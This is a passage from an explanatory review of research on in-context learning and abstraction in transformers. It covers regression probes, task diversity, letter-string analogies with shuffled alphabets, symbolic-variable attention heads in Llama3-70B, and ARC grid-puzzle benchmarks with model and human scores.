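The order makes sense, because least squares needs the sum to calculate w. But the probes were small neural networks that could read every position in the prompt, and they did better than linear probes. A probe that flexible might work out w from the examples by itself. Two checks make this less likely. The probes did badly on the model's input layer, which contains all the examples before the model has processed them. They were also much worse at recovering the sum from a second transformer, which was trained with the same w in every prompt and so didn't need to infer it from the examples.

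Akyürek and colleagues did not intervene on w, so their probes show only that w is available. The claim that the model uses w to make predictions rests on how well those predictions fit. An intervention experiment would still be needed to show that w is a world representation in the full sense.

It would also represent a very small world, consisting of four numbers and a single law, in which nothing changes over time. The law has the same form in every prompt, and the probed model learns that form in training, so it never has to infer it from the examples. Someone who infers from a few observations that a drug causes a rash has to consider many kinds of explanation, while the transformer only has to estimate the unknown values in one.

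### How many functions a model needs to see in training

Most of these experiments used a new function for every training prompt, so the model could not memorise the functions. In ordinary text, however, many tasks recur. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers on a fixed set of M functions and varied M. Each input was a list of eight numbers, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the outputs were noisy.

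They compared each model with two ideal learners. A *recall learner* assumes that the function is one of the M in training. It averages them, giving function w^(i) a weight proportional to

exp(−(1/2σ²) Σ_j (y_j − w^(i)·x_j)²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, so functions that fit the examples badly count for almost nothing. This is the Bayesian account of the previous section, with the training functions as the stored concepts. The other learner is ridge regression, which assumes only that w came from a normal distribution.

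For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, training included only w = 1 and w = 3, and σ² is 0.25. A new function has w = 5, and the first example is 1 → 5. The recall learner puts nearly all its weight on w = 3 and keeps it there no matter how many more examples it gets. Ridge regression estimates w at 4 after the first example and at 4.7 after three more identical examples.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the recall learner, doing very well on functions from training and badly on new ones. With more training functions, they beat the recall learner on new ones by a growing margin, and by 2¹⁵ (32,768) they were about as good as ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also tested functions halfway between two training functions. A model trained on 32 functions failed on these, as the recall learner does, but one trained on 2¹⁵ did well.

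The team tested whether these models still recall training functions, only vaguely. They blurred the recall learner so that it also covered functions near those in training. Even with the best possible amount of blur, it did worse on new functions than the transformer.

The *task-diversity threshold* is the number of training functions at which the effect of further training reverses. Below it, more training on the same functions made the models more like the recall learner, and above it, more like ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions. It only about doubled when the inputs doubled in length, whereas the number of functions needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with input length. In this setting, models can therefore generalise from a small sample of the possible functions.

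Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation for why either strategy wins. Ridge regression is a short rule, while recall requires a stored list of functions but predicts the training data better. Their formula for how strongly a model leans towards recall is

log odds of recall = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C.

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much recall lowers the training loss, and C is a penalty for recall's greater complexity, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data for each strategy. Early in training, the penalty is larger than the first term, and the model uses the general rule. As N grows, the first term can exceed the penalty, and the model then switches to recall and loses its ability to handle new functions. More training functions make C larger and ΔL smaller, so the switch comes later.

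With only three fitted parameters, the formula predicted the outputs of transformers on regression with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. It also explains why a model can find the general rule first and abandon it later, which a simple contrast between memorising and understanding would not explain.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós's team about what happens above the threshold. In a simpler task, estimating the mix of balls in an urn, they found that models slowly drifted towards recall even when training was very diverse. The threshold might only mark the point where the switch to recall takes longer than anyone has trained for. Raventós and colleagues had anticipated this possibility and trained some small models for four times as long, but did not see them switch.

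Two newer papers give some support for a real threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used sequences of symbols that follow random transition rules. With more than about 256 sets of rules, models could memorise only some of them, and extrapolation suggests they would memorise none above about 5,000. In the simplified model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on test prompts rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100. Neither result rules out a very late switch in a large transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues themselves accept that the switch might never happen if there are so many functions that the two strategies give nearly the same answers.

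### Whether language models work this way

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, although they expected their findings to "only explain a limited part of a complex process". Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that evidence from regression models that a transformer can run gradient descent does not show that language models do. The regression models were trained only to learn in context, on the same family of functions used to test them, while a language model acquires the ability by training on ordinary text.

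Shen and colleagues also tested LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta. A gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but LLaMA's predictions changed with the order of the demonstrations. Training on the examples one at a time also gives results that depend on order, but LLaMA's predictions varied more than those results did. Fine-tuning the model on a handful of demonstrations also led to quite different predictions than putting the same demonstrations in the prompt. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave only 42% accuracy, and reaching 69% took 512 examples.

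Shen and colleagues' other main argument seems weaker. LLaMA's weights are not as sparse as those von Oswald's team worked out by hand, which are more than 99.99% zeros in places, but many other sets of weights would perform the same calculation. The fine-tuning comparison also has a gap. The original proposal concerns a small model held in the hidden states, and fine-tuning LLaMA's own weights may not imitate that. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only parts of the network, but they could not try every possible part. They conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis, which seems right.

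Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revive the idea in a form that applies to softmax attention and to any prompt. Let a be the output of an attention layer without the demonstrations and a′ its output with them. The MLP that follows begins by multiplying this output by a matrix of weights, W. Removing the demonstrations and changing W by

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

leaves the result exactly the same, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. So the demonstrations have the same effect as a small change to the weights, and since the equation is exact, it holds whatever the order of the demonstrations.

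But the result holds for almost everything else too, including prompts that contain no task and untrained networks. It also requires a different ΔW for each new input, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all of them. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes can take the form of gradient descent, but they concede that this is largely algebra, since any series of changes can be written that way. To connect this to fitting a function, they choose particular weights for a layer of linear attention, which gives the same single gradient step as von Oswald and colleagues. Their experimental comparison with fine-tuning also uses linear functions, so it doesn't answer Shen's question about models trained on text.

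## Letter-string analogies and rules such as ABA

Here is an analogy problem in the ordinary alphabet:

```
a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?
```

Most people answer "i j k m", because in the first line the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. The next problem is the same except that the alphabet has a new order (only the first half is shown):

```
New order: x y l k w b f z t n j r q ...
x y l k → x y l w
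t n j r → ?
```

The letter after r is now q, so the answer is "t n j q". The transformers that fitted linear functions were trained only on that task, whereas a language model must solve these problems using what it learned from ordinary text. That text contains the usual alphabet many times, so a model could produce "i j k m" largely from memory. In the shuffled alphabet, remembering that m follows l doesn't help, and the model can reuse only the relation between the letters.

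### GPT-3 and the students

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string problems in the 1980s as a miniature world for studying analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave a set of these problems to a version of GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. The problems involved six kinds of change: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forwards in the alphabet, moving the first letter backwards, deleting a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter, and sorting. Harder problems also included up to three "generalizations", which are differences between the example line and the line to be completed, such as doubled letters or reversed order.

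GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, so if a student got half the problems right, GPT-3 would get about 64%. Each added generalization roughly halved GPT-3's odds and cut the students' odds by a third. The kinds of problem that were hard for students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7. GPT-3 even did well on problems that applied a letter pattern to words, such as applying "a b c → a b d" to "cold cool warm".

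Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 has a very general ability to find and extend relational patterns, and suggested that it may have developed mechanisms like those behind human analogy. The pattern of difficulty that GPT-3 shares with people is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Hodel and West (2024) point out in *Response* that people may write fewer solutions to the problems they find hard, which would leave fewer in the training data.

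### Shuffled alphabets and comprehension checks

Hodel and West tested GPT-3 and 121 students on the shuffled alphabet above, with steps of two places instead of one. The students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It held up only for deleting a repeated letter and for sorting, where a model can reuse the given letters without working out a new one.

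A model might fail such a test because it doesn't understand the instruction to use a different alphabet. Researchers therefore add a *comprehension check*, an easier question about the changed convention. Hodel and West's check used a shuffled alphabet but kept steps of one place. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on five of the six kinds of change. This threshold is lenient, since a model could meet it after losing two thirds of its accuracy.

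In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested about 260 people and three OpenAI models. On problems without generalizations, people got 75% right on average across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet became less familiar, especially with symbols.

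The contrast was smaller on harder problems, partly because people struggled too. With three generalizations, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

To check comprehension, Lewis and Mitchell showed the models an alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even when one of the two letters had moved, and the previous letter 97% of the time, so its failures were not due to misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-3 answered 82% of the next-letter questions correctly for moved letters.

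But the next-letter check is much easier than the problems, because it states the relation ("next") that the model has to discover in the analogy. A model could also pass the check without any idea of alphabetical order, by finding the letter in the printed alphabet and copying the one after it.

### The counting explanation

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attribute the models' errors to difficulty with counting. To see that "x y l k → x y l w" moves the last letter by one place rather than two, a model has to know where k and w are in the shuffled alphabet. When GPT-4 was asked how far apart two letters of that alphabet were, it was right only 10.8% of the time, although the distance was never more than two places.

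Webb and colleagues then let GPT-4 write and run computer code. Without being told to, it used code to replace letters with their positions, which turns the problem above into this one:

```
1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 5
9 10 11 12 → ?
```

The answer, 9 10 11 13, translates back to "t n j q". GPT-4's accuracy on shuffled alphabets was 21.7% without code, but with code it roughly matched that of 196 people recruited online. When the team told the code-writing version not to run any code, its accuracy dropped to 22.5%. Writing out a chain of thought helped, but less than code did.

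In their preprint, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) gave GPT-4 ten problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two places. GPT-4 solved only the one problem where it used code to measure the step, as the counting explanation predicts. It did just as well on a second shuffled alphabet that the team had made up, so it can't have been recalling problems that Hodel and West had put online.

"Human level" was not very high, though. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right. It failed all 20 problems that required correcting a wrong letter, although 16 of its answers followed some other rule that also fitted the example. Webb's participants found steps of two places clearly harder than steps of one, but Hodel and West's students seemed to find them about equally hard, so the human standard depends partly on who takes the test.

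Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that a person can see that q comes after r without knowing that r is the 12th letter, and that the problems were meant to test an abstract idea of "next" that applies to any ordered list. Converting the letters to numbers replaces an unfamiliar order with the familiar order of numbers. Webb and colleagues answer that translating a strange problem into a familiar one is a large part of what analogy is for, and that GPT-4 came up with the translation by itself.

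GPT-4 could find the rule once code gave it the letters' positions, which is hard to explain if it could only imitate familiar letter strings. But a solver with a robust concept of "next" would not need code to apply it to 26 letters printed in the prompt.

Lewis and Mitchell found another result that counting can't explain. The original study included "digit matrices", 3-by-3 grids of numbers with the bottom-right cell missing. GPT-3 beat students on these, and *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) confirmed the main effects with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify the gap's position, and the change requires no extra counting. The accuracy probably fell because GPT-4 continues text from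 left to right, which makes a gap at the end easier to fill. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, so unfamiliar material doesn't always cause problems.

### The same problems in 2026

Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 problems each from the benchmark that Webb and colleagues used in their reply:

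| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier study, people averaged 51.5% on steps of two places, so four of the five models beat them. GPT-5.4 got 89% on steps of one place at its lowest reasoning setting, so some of its success comes from longer reasoning. The weaker models' errors were very uneven. With steps of two places, Qwen3.8-27B corrected a wrong letter in only 3% of problems and GLM-5.3 in 7%.

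These problems may no longer be new to a model, because the shuffled alphabet has been online since 2023. Long and colleagues used only that alphabet and recommend testing others. Memorisation alone seems unlikely to explain the results, since all five developers could have collected the same web pages, yet their models' scores range from 29.5% to 97.3%. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores show that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not fail because of a limit common to all language models. They don't show why the older models failed, or how the newer ones succeed.

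### Three stages in Llama3-70B

Taylor Webb, who led the original study, has since worked with other researchers to find out what happens inside a model when it applies an abstract rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a simpler task than letter strings, with prompts like this one:

```
lamp ^ river ^ lamp
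seven ^ chalk ^ seven
goat ^ paper ^
```

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "goat". If the first two lines ended in "river" and "chalk", the rule would be ABB and the answer "paper". Psychologists used rules of this kind in the 1990s to argue that human thought, even in infants, involves symbols. Yang and colleagues picked the words at random, so associations between them don't help predict the answer. An ordinary induction circuit doesn't help either, because the prompt ends in "^" and "goat" never follows an earlier "^".

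Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% of these prompts right. Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it. When they find a match, they record the position of the matching word and mostly leave out the word itself. At the second "lamp", they record something like "same as the first word", which amounts to the variable A.
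2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, look back from the end of the prompt to these records. Both examples ended in A, so the heads predict that A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, find the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished line, "goat", and copy it to the output. Programmers call this step dereferencing: using a variable to look up its value.

To test whether the heads do this, the team made interventions with pairs of prompts. Here is a pair shortened to one example each:

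```
lamp ^ river ^ lamp        river ^ lamp ^ lamp
goat ^ paper ^             paper ^ goat ^
```

The left prompt follows ABA and the right one ABB, but both have "lamp" as the third word and "goat" as the answer. Suppose the researchers run the left prompt but replace a head's output at the third word with its output from the right prompt. If the head carries only the word, the answer should stay "goat". If it carries the word's role in the pattern, the model should apply ABB to "goat ^ paper" and answer "paper". The head can't produce that change by passing on either prompt's answer, since both answers are "goat".

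The team measured the effect of each replacement as

s = [z\*(paper) − z\*(goat)] − [z(paper) − z(goat)],

where z is the score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities, and z\* is the score after the replacement. A large s means that the replacement pushed the model towards the predicted answer. They ran a separate test for each group of heads:

- For symbol abstraction heads, they replaced outputs at the third word of each example, as above.
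- For symbolic induction heads, they used the same kind of pair but replaced outputs at the end of the prompt, where the model has to predict a role.
- For retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same in both prompts and swapped the two words in the unfinished line. Replacing outputs at the end should then change the word that the model retrieves.

Each test singled out a fairly small set of heads, in early, middle and late layers respectively. Removing the top-scoring heads of any one group quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had the same effect only when almost all of them were removed. The heads also attended to the words that the proposal predicts. The tests of individual heads are small (20 prompts for the replacements and another 20 for the removals), but several kinds of evidence agree.

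The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads (scores for the two correlate at only 0.13). They overlap heavily (a correlation of 0.82) with the heads that produce function vectors, the task representations that Todd and colleagues found. This suggests that a model might build a function vector by finding which role comes next in each demonstration.

The variables are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two groups across prompts and found that outputs for the same role were mostly alike whatever the words, but outputs for the same word were also somewhat alike. They suggest that these traces of specific words might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

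### Training data that produces role representations

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied what makes a network learn to represent roles by training transformers from scratch on the rules ABA and ABB. Each prompt had one complete example and two tokens of a second. Most of the models were about as large as GPT-2 Small, with around 90 million parameters.

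They tested for role representations by swapping them. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the third token over many ABA prompts, which gives e_A, and over matching ABB prompts, which gives e_B. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the hidden state h at that token to

h − e_A + e_B.

This should replace the role without changing the token. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer the other rule requires.

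In one experiment, Li and Webb controlled how often a token always had the same role during training. If "lamp" only ever appears as A, a model that sees "lamp" in third place can infer ABA without comparing it with any other token. This is a shortcut, like the ruler in the skin photographs. The flip rate was 98% when no tokens had fixed roles and near zero when every token did, even though the models trained on fixed roles still got almost every ordinary test prompt right. The models' behaviour differed only when the researchers reversed the roles at test time. With 100 tokens, the models trained on fixed roles then failed.

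More varied data of other kinds also helped:

| What varied | Less varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Li and Webb measured the last two rows when the models first became accurate. With much longer training, even the models with small vocabularies switched from some statistical solution, which already worked well on new prompts, to role representations. In the regression experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, models shifted from a general rule to recall. So the two kinds of solution don't always develop in the same order, and a model's accuracy at one moment may not show which kind it is using.

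The same pattern appeared in a task about pairing names with attributes. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall". Swapping the internal tag that links a name to its attribute changed the answer every time after unbiased training, but only 44% of the time when each token had been only a name or only an attribute throughout training.

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might seem necessary for symbols. The flip rate stayed at 100% when queries, keys and values came from the same weights, and at about 90% when a small network replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys. They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and takes the whole prompt as one list of numbers. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to become accurate.

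In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that, on tasks like telling "same" from "different", perceptrons like Li and Webb's fail on symbols absent from training, however much data they get, while wide enough transformers can succeed given enough varied data. Li and Webb's result concerns a different kind of novelty, so the two need not conflict. Li and Webb's perceptron trained on 5 million prompts with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, so it saw each token about 2,000 times. It had to handle new combinations of familiar tokens, which is easier than handling unseen ones. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that large transformers fail to copy a symbol that was absent from training, unless the designer changes the architecture slightly.

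Li and Webb's small transformers had symbol abstraction heads, but lacked the other two groups of heads that Yang's team found in Llama3-70B, symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. Instead, early layers stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the hidden state, one for each role. Later layers then rotated the hidden state differently depending on the rule, moving the right token into the part that determines the output. Li and Webb suspect that the two missing groups would form only with more varied rules, but they haven't tested this.

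### What "symbolic" means here

Yang and colleagues describe their findings as strikingly at odds with the view that language models only retrieve and imitate. This seems right for ABA and ABB. The words are random, the model represents their roles largely separately from the words themselves, and changing a role changes the answer as predicted, so the roles are abstractions in the ordinary sense. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which Webb co-wrote, similarly argues that some circuits in language models directly implement forms of symbol processing.

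But "symbolic" can suggest much more than this. In a programming language or in logic, symbols combine into expressions, which can become parts of larger expressions, and the same few operations work at every level. ABA and ABB require none of this. With two possible rules, a model needs only one piece of information, whether the third word matches the first or the second, and a way to use it as a switch. The flip rate shows that such a switch exists and doesn't depend on particular words. Li and Webb conclude from a plain perceptron's 100% score that symbols need no special architecture. The score could also mean that the flip rate is an easy test of symbols, which seems at least as plausible, especially since how the perceptron implements the role is still unknown.

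There is also evidence that the representations that steer a model are less abstract than "symbol" implies. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) defines an abstract representation as one that stays the same when the language or format of a problem changes, and reports that function vectors fail this test. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the vectors for a concept such as "antonym" are nearly unrelated when they come from open-ended and from multiple-choice questions. Other heads represent the concept more consistently across formats and languages, but have less influence on the answer. Since the symbolic induction heads are largely the ones that produce function vectors, their "variables" may also depend on how the prompt is laid out. Neither paper shows this directly for ABA, but repeating Yang's replacements across different layouts would test it.

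The circuit also does not yet explain how models solve letter-string analogies. ABA depends only on whether two words are the same, which attention can easily compute. For the shuffled alphabet, the model has to work out from the prompt which letter follows which, then apply that order to letters elsewhere in the prompt. Neither Yang's team nor Li and Webb traced how a model solves such a problem, so GPT-5.4 may do it in a quite different way.

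## Grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

Letter-string problems use only a few kinds of change, so a model that has learned those changes has learned most of what the test requires. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which every puzzle is meant to have its own rule. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version, and the solver has to transform a new grid in the same way. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

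Chollet wanted to separate the ability to generalise from stored skill. Enough practice can make a program very good at chess without making it any better at unfamiliar games, but practising one ARC puzzle should help little with the next. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thought people are born with or acquire very early, such as the concept of an object, small numbers and basic geometry. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claim that ARC "enables fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans".

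Here is a tiny puzzle in the format that language models usually get, with a number for each colour:

```
3 5 8 → 5
2 4 9 → 4
1 6 7 →
```

In colours, the first line is a row of green, grey and cyan squares that turns into one grey square. Most people would probably infer that the answer is the middle colour, but the second-smallest number also fits both demonstrations, and both rules give 6 (magenta) for the last line. On a row like 7 1 6, the colour rule gives 1 and the number rule gives 6. The number rule is a shortcut because it depends on how the colours happen to be numbered.

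### Scores on the three versions of ARC

ARC was hard for AI systems until late 2024. That year's ARC Prize competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of a hidden set of puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54%. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with more computation. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

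The organisers now call this version ARC-AGI-1. They followed it with ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 competition was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step then inspects and revises their answers. One version also used reinforcement learning on records of earlier attempts. Such a system has not seen the puzzles in the hidden set, but it is already familiar with puzzles of this kind, and Chollet hoped to make practice at them useless.

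ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in the same two set-ups. Faisal gives Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% as the best result in the notes-only set-up.

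A model can therefore score low because the software limits what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is hard to explain by trial and error. According to ARC Prize, it wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. These rules are a world model in the sense that they describe how the state changes, but the model keeps them at least partly in writing, so they aren't direct evidence of a world representation in its hidden states.

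### Scoring the rule as well as the grid

ARC scores count only finished grids, so they don't show whether a model's rule was to pick the middle colour or the second-smallest number. Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule as well. They used ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, making 480 test grids in total.

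The team tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the puzzles either as numbers or as images, with or without the ability to run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people saw images. Both people and models got one attempt. These are the percentages of correct grids for models at medium reasoning effort:

| | Numbers | Numbers, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
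|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

Beger and colleagues then sorted the stated rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations without capturing that concept, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. When four annotators independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

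One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects from a grid, and Claude stated that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, similar to the one above, the answer was the middle colour. Claude and Gemini both picked the second-smallest of the rarest numbers and got the grid right.

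When o3 worked with numbers and Python, 21% of its correct grids came with an unintended rule and another 6% with an incorrect one. The combined share was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people.

The human figure of 7% is uncertain. The team could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, because they were missing or unclear. Of the rules it could classify, 9% were unintended or incorrect. If all the unclassified rules were also unintended or incorrect, the human total would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, since many people probably just wrote carelessly, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 percentage points.

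The rule a model states may also differ from whatever produced its grid. Beger and colleagues found that the two matched in more than 90% of cases (98% for o3 with numbers). A match is weak evidence when the grid is correct, because an intended and an unintended rule can both lead to the same correct grid. It is more convincing when the grid is wrong. Just over half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule, and in those cases o3 mostly made the mistake that its stated rule would produce.

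The shortcuts also lowered accuracy, according to the team's percentages. With numbers and Python, o3 stated an intended rule for about 275 of the 480 test grids and got 96% of those right. It stated an unintended rule for about 137 and got only 55% right. These unintended rules often failed even on the puzzles' own test grids, which weren't designed to expose them.

With Python, o3's accuracy fell from 75.6% on puzzles given as numbers to 29.2% on puzzles given as images, but the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule fell only from 57% to 40%. Many errors came from misreading the image, such as getting the grid size wrong. Accuracy alone would therefore overestimate o3's grasp of the concepts when it works with numbers and underestimate it when it works with images.

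A model's rule for a puzzle also often changed between runs. When the team ran the models three times on 48 test grids, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. o3 stated the intended rule for 86% of the test grids in at least one of its runs with numbers, so it could find the intended rule for many more grids than it did in any single run.

### Ten test grids for every puzzle

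A single test grid often can't expose a shortcut. In the puzzle with three colours, the number rule is right whenever the middle colour has the middle number, which is a third of the time if the colours are random. With ten test rows, the number rule would almost certainly get at least one right, but it would have only a 1 in 59,049 chance of getting them all right.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used this idea to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. They wrote a generator that combines a *layout* (such as a hollow box with markers around it), a *selector* (such as "objects inside the box") and an *action* (such as "recolour them green"). Each puzzle is a small program, so it can produce as many examples as needed. They gave each puzzle three demonstrations and ten test grids, reviewed all the puzzles by hand,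 and corrected the 6% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

The tests covered only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of test grids right on average. It did well on "center" (83%) and "above and below" (73%) but badly on "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to apply a rule consistently, but some of these failures could be slips. A model that always had the right rule but made a mistake in one grid out of ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The model also answers with one grid at a time, so it may work out the rule again for each test grid and sometimes reach a different one, as happened in the repeated runs of Beger and colleagues. People would also fail many of these ten-grid tests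 if they did no better than their 73% on the original ConceptARC.

Another experiment suggests that too many possible rules fit three demonstrations. The team trained VARC, a small network with 18 million parameters, on the demonstrations of all 1,600 puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got all ten test grids right for 2% of puzzles. With 24, that rose to 58%, far more than any of the language models achieved. Extra demonstrations rule out shortcuts, which probably explains part of the gain, but more data also helps this kind of training for other reasons. Since VARC learned by changing its weights, the comparison doesn't show how language models would do with 24 demonstrations in the prompt.

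### Hidden states grouped by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for the concepts inside the models. They saved the hidden state at the end of the third demonstration, when a model has the information it needs to infer the rule. To reduce the influence of particular grids, they averaged this hidden state over eight sets of demonstrations for each puzzle. They then measured how often two puzzles with the same label were closer together than two with different labels:

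P[ d(h_i, h_j) < d(h_i, h_k) ]

Here d is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two hidden states. Puzzles i and j share a label, such as the action "recolour", and puzzle k has a different one. A score of 50% is chance.

In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, layout had the highest score. By layer 39, the action scored highest (73.4%), followed by the concept (64.5%), the layout (62.5%) and the selector (57.7%). So "recolour what is inside the box" tends to be closer to "recolour what is above the line" than to "remove what is inside the box". The model seems to represent what to do more distinctly than which objects to do it to, although solving the puzzle requires both.

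Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the team repeated the comparison using only puzzles with similar layouts, colours, grid sizes and numbers of changed cells. The score for actions fell only to 71.6%. A direct comparison of these visual features, without the model, scored 60%. Some of the grouping must therefore come from the model's processing, but the gap of about 12 points is modest.

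Mondorf and colleagues point out that all of this evidence is correlational. An intervention like those with function vectors could test for a causal role by shifting a puzzle's hidden state from the "recolour" group towards the "remove" group and checking whether the model starts to delete objects. They suggest an experiment of this kind but have not run it.

### Whether an unintended rule can be abstract

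An unintended rule isn't logically wrong, since it fits all the demonstrations. Beger and colleagues don't consider such rules incorrect, only different from what they would expect a person to find. But some of these rules lack abstraction because they depend on surface details. Renumbering the colours would leave the three-colour puzzle looking the same to a person, but it could change the answer the number rule gives.

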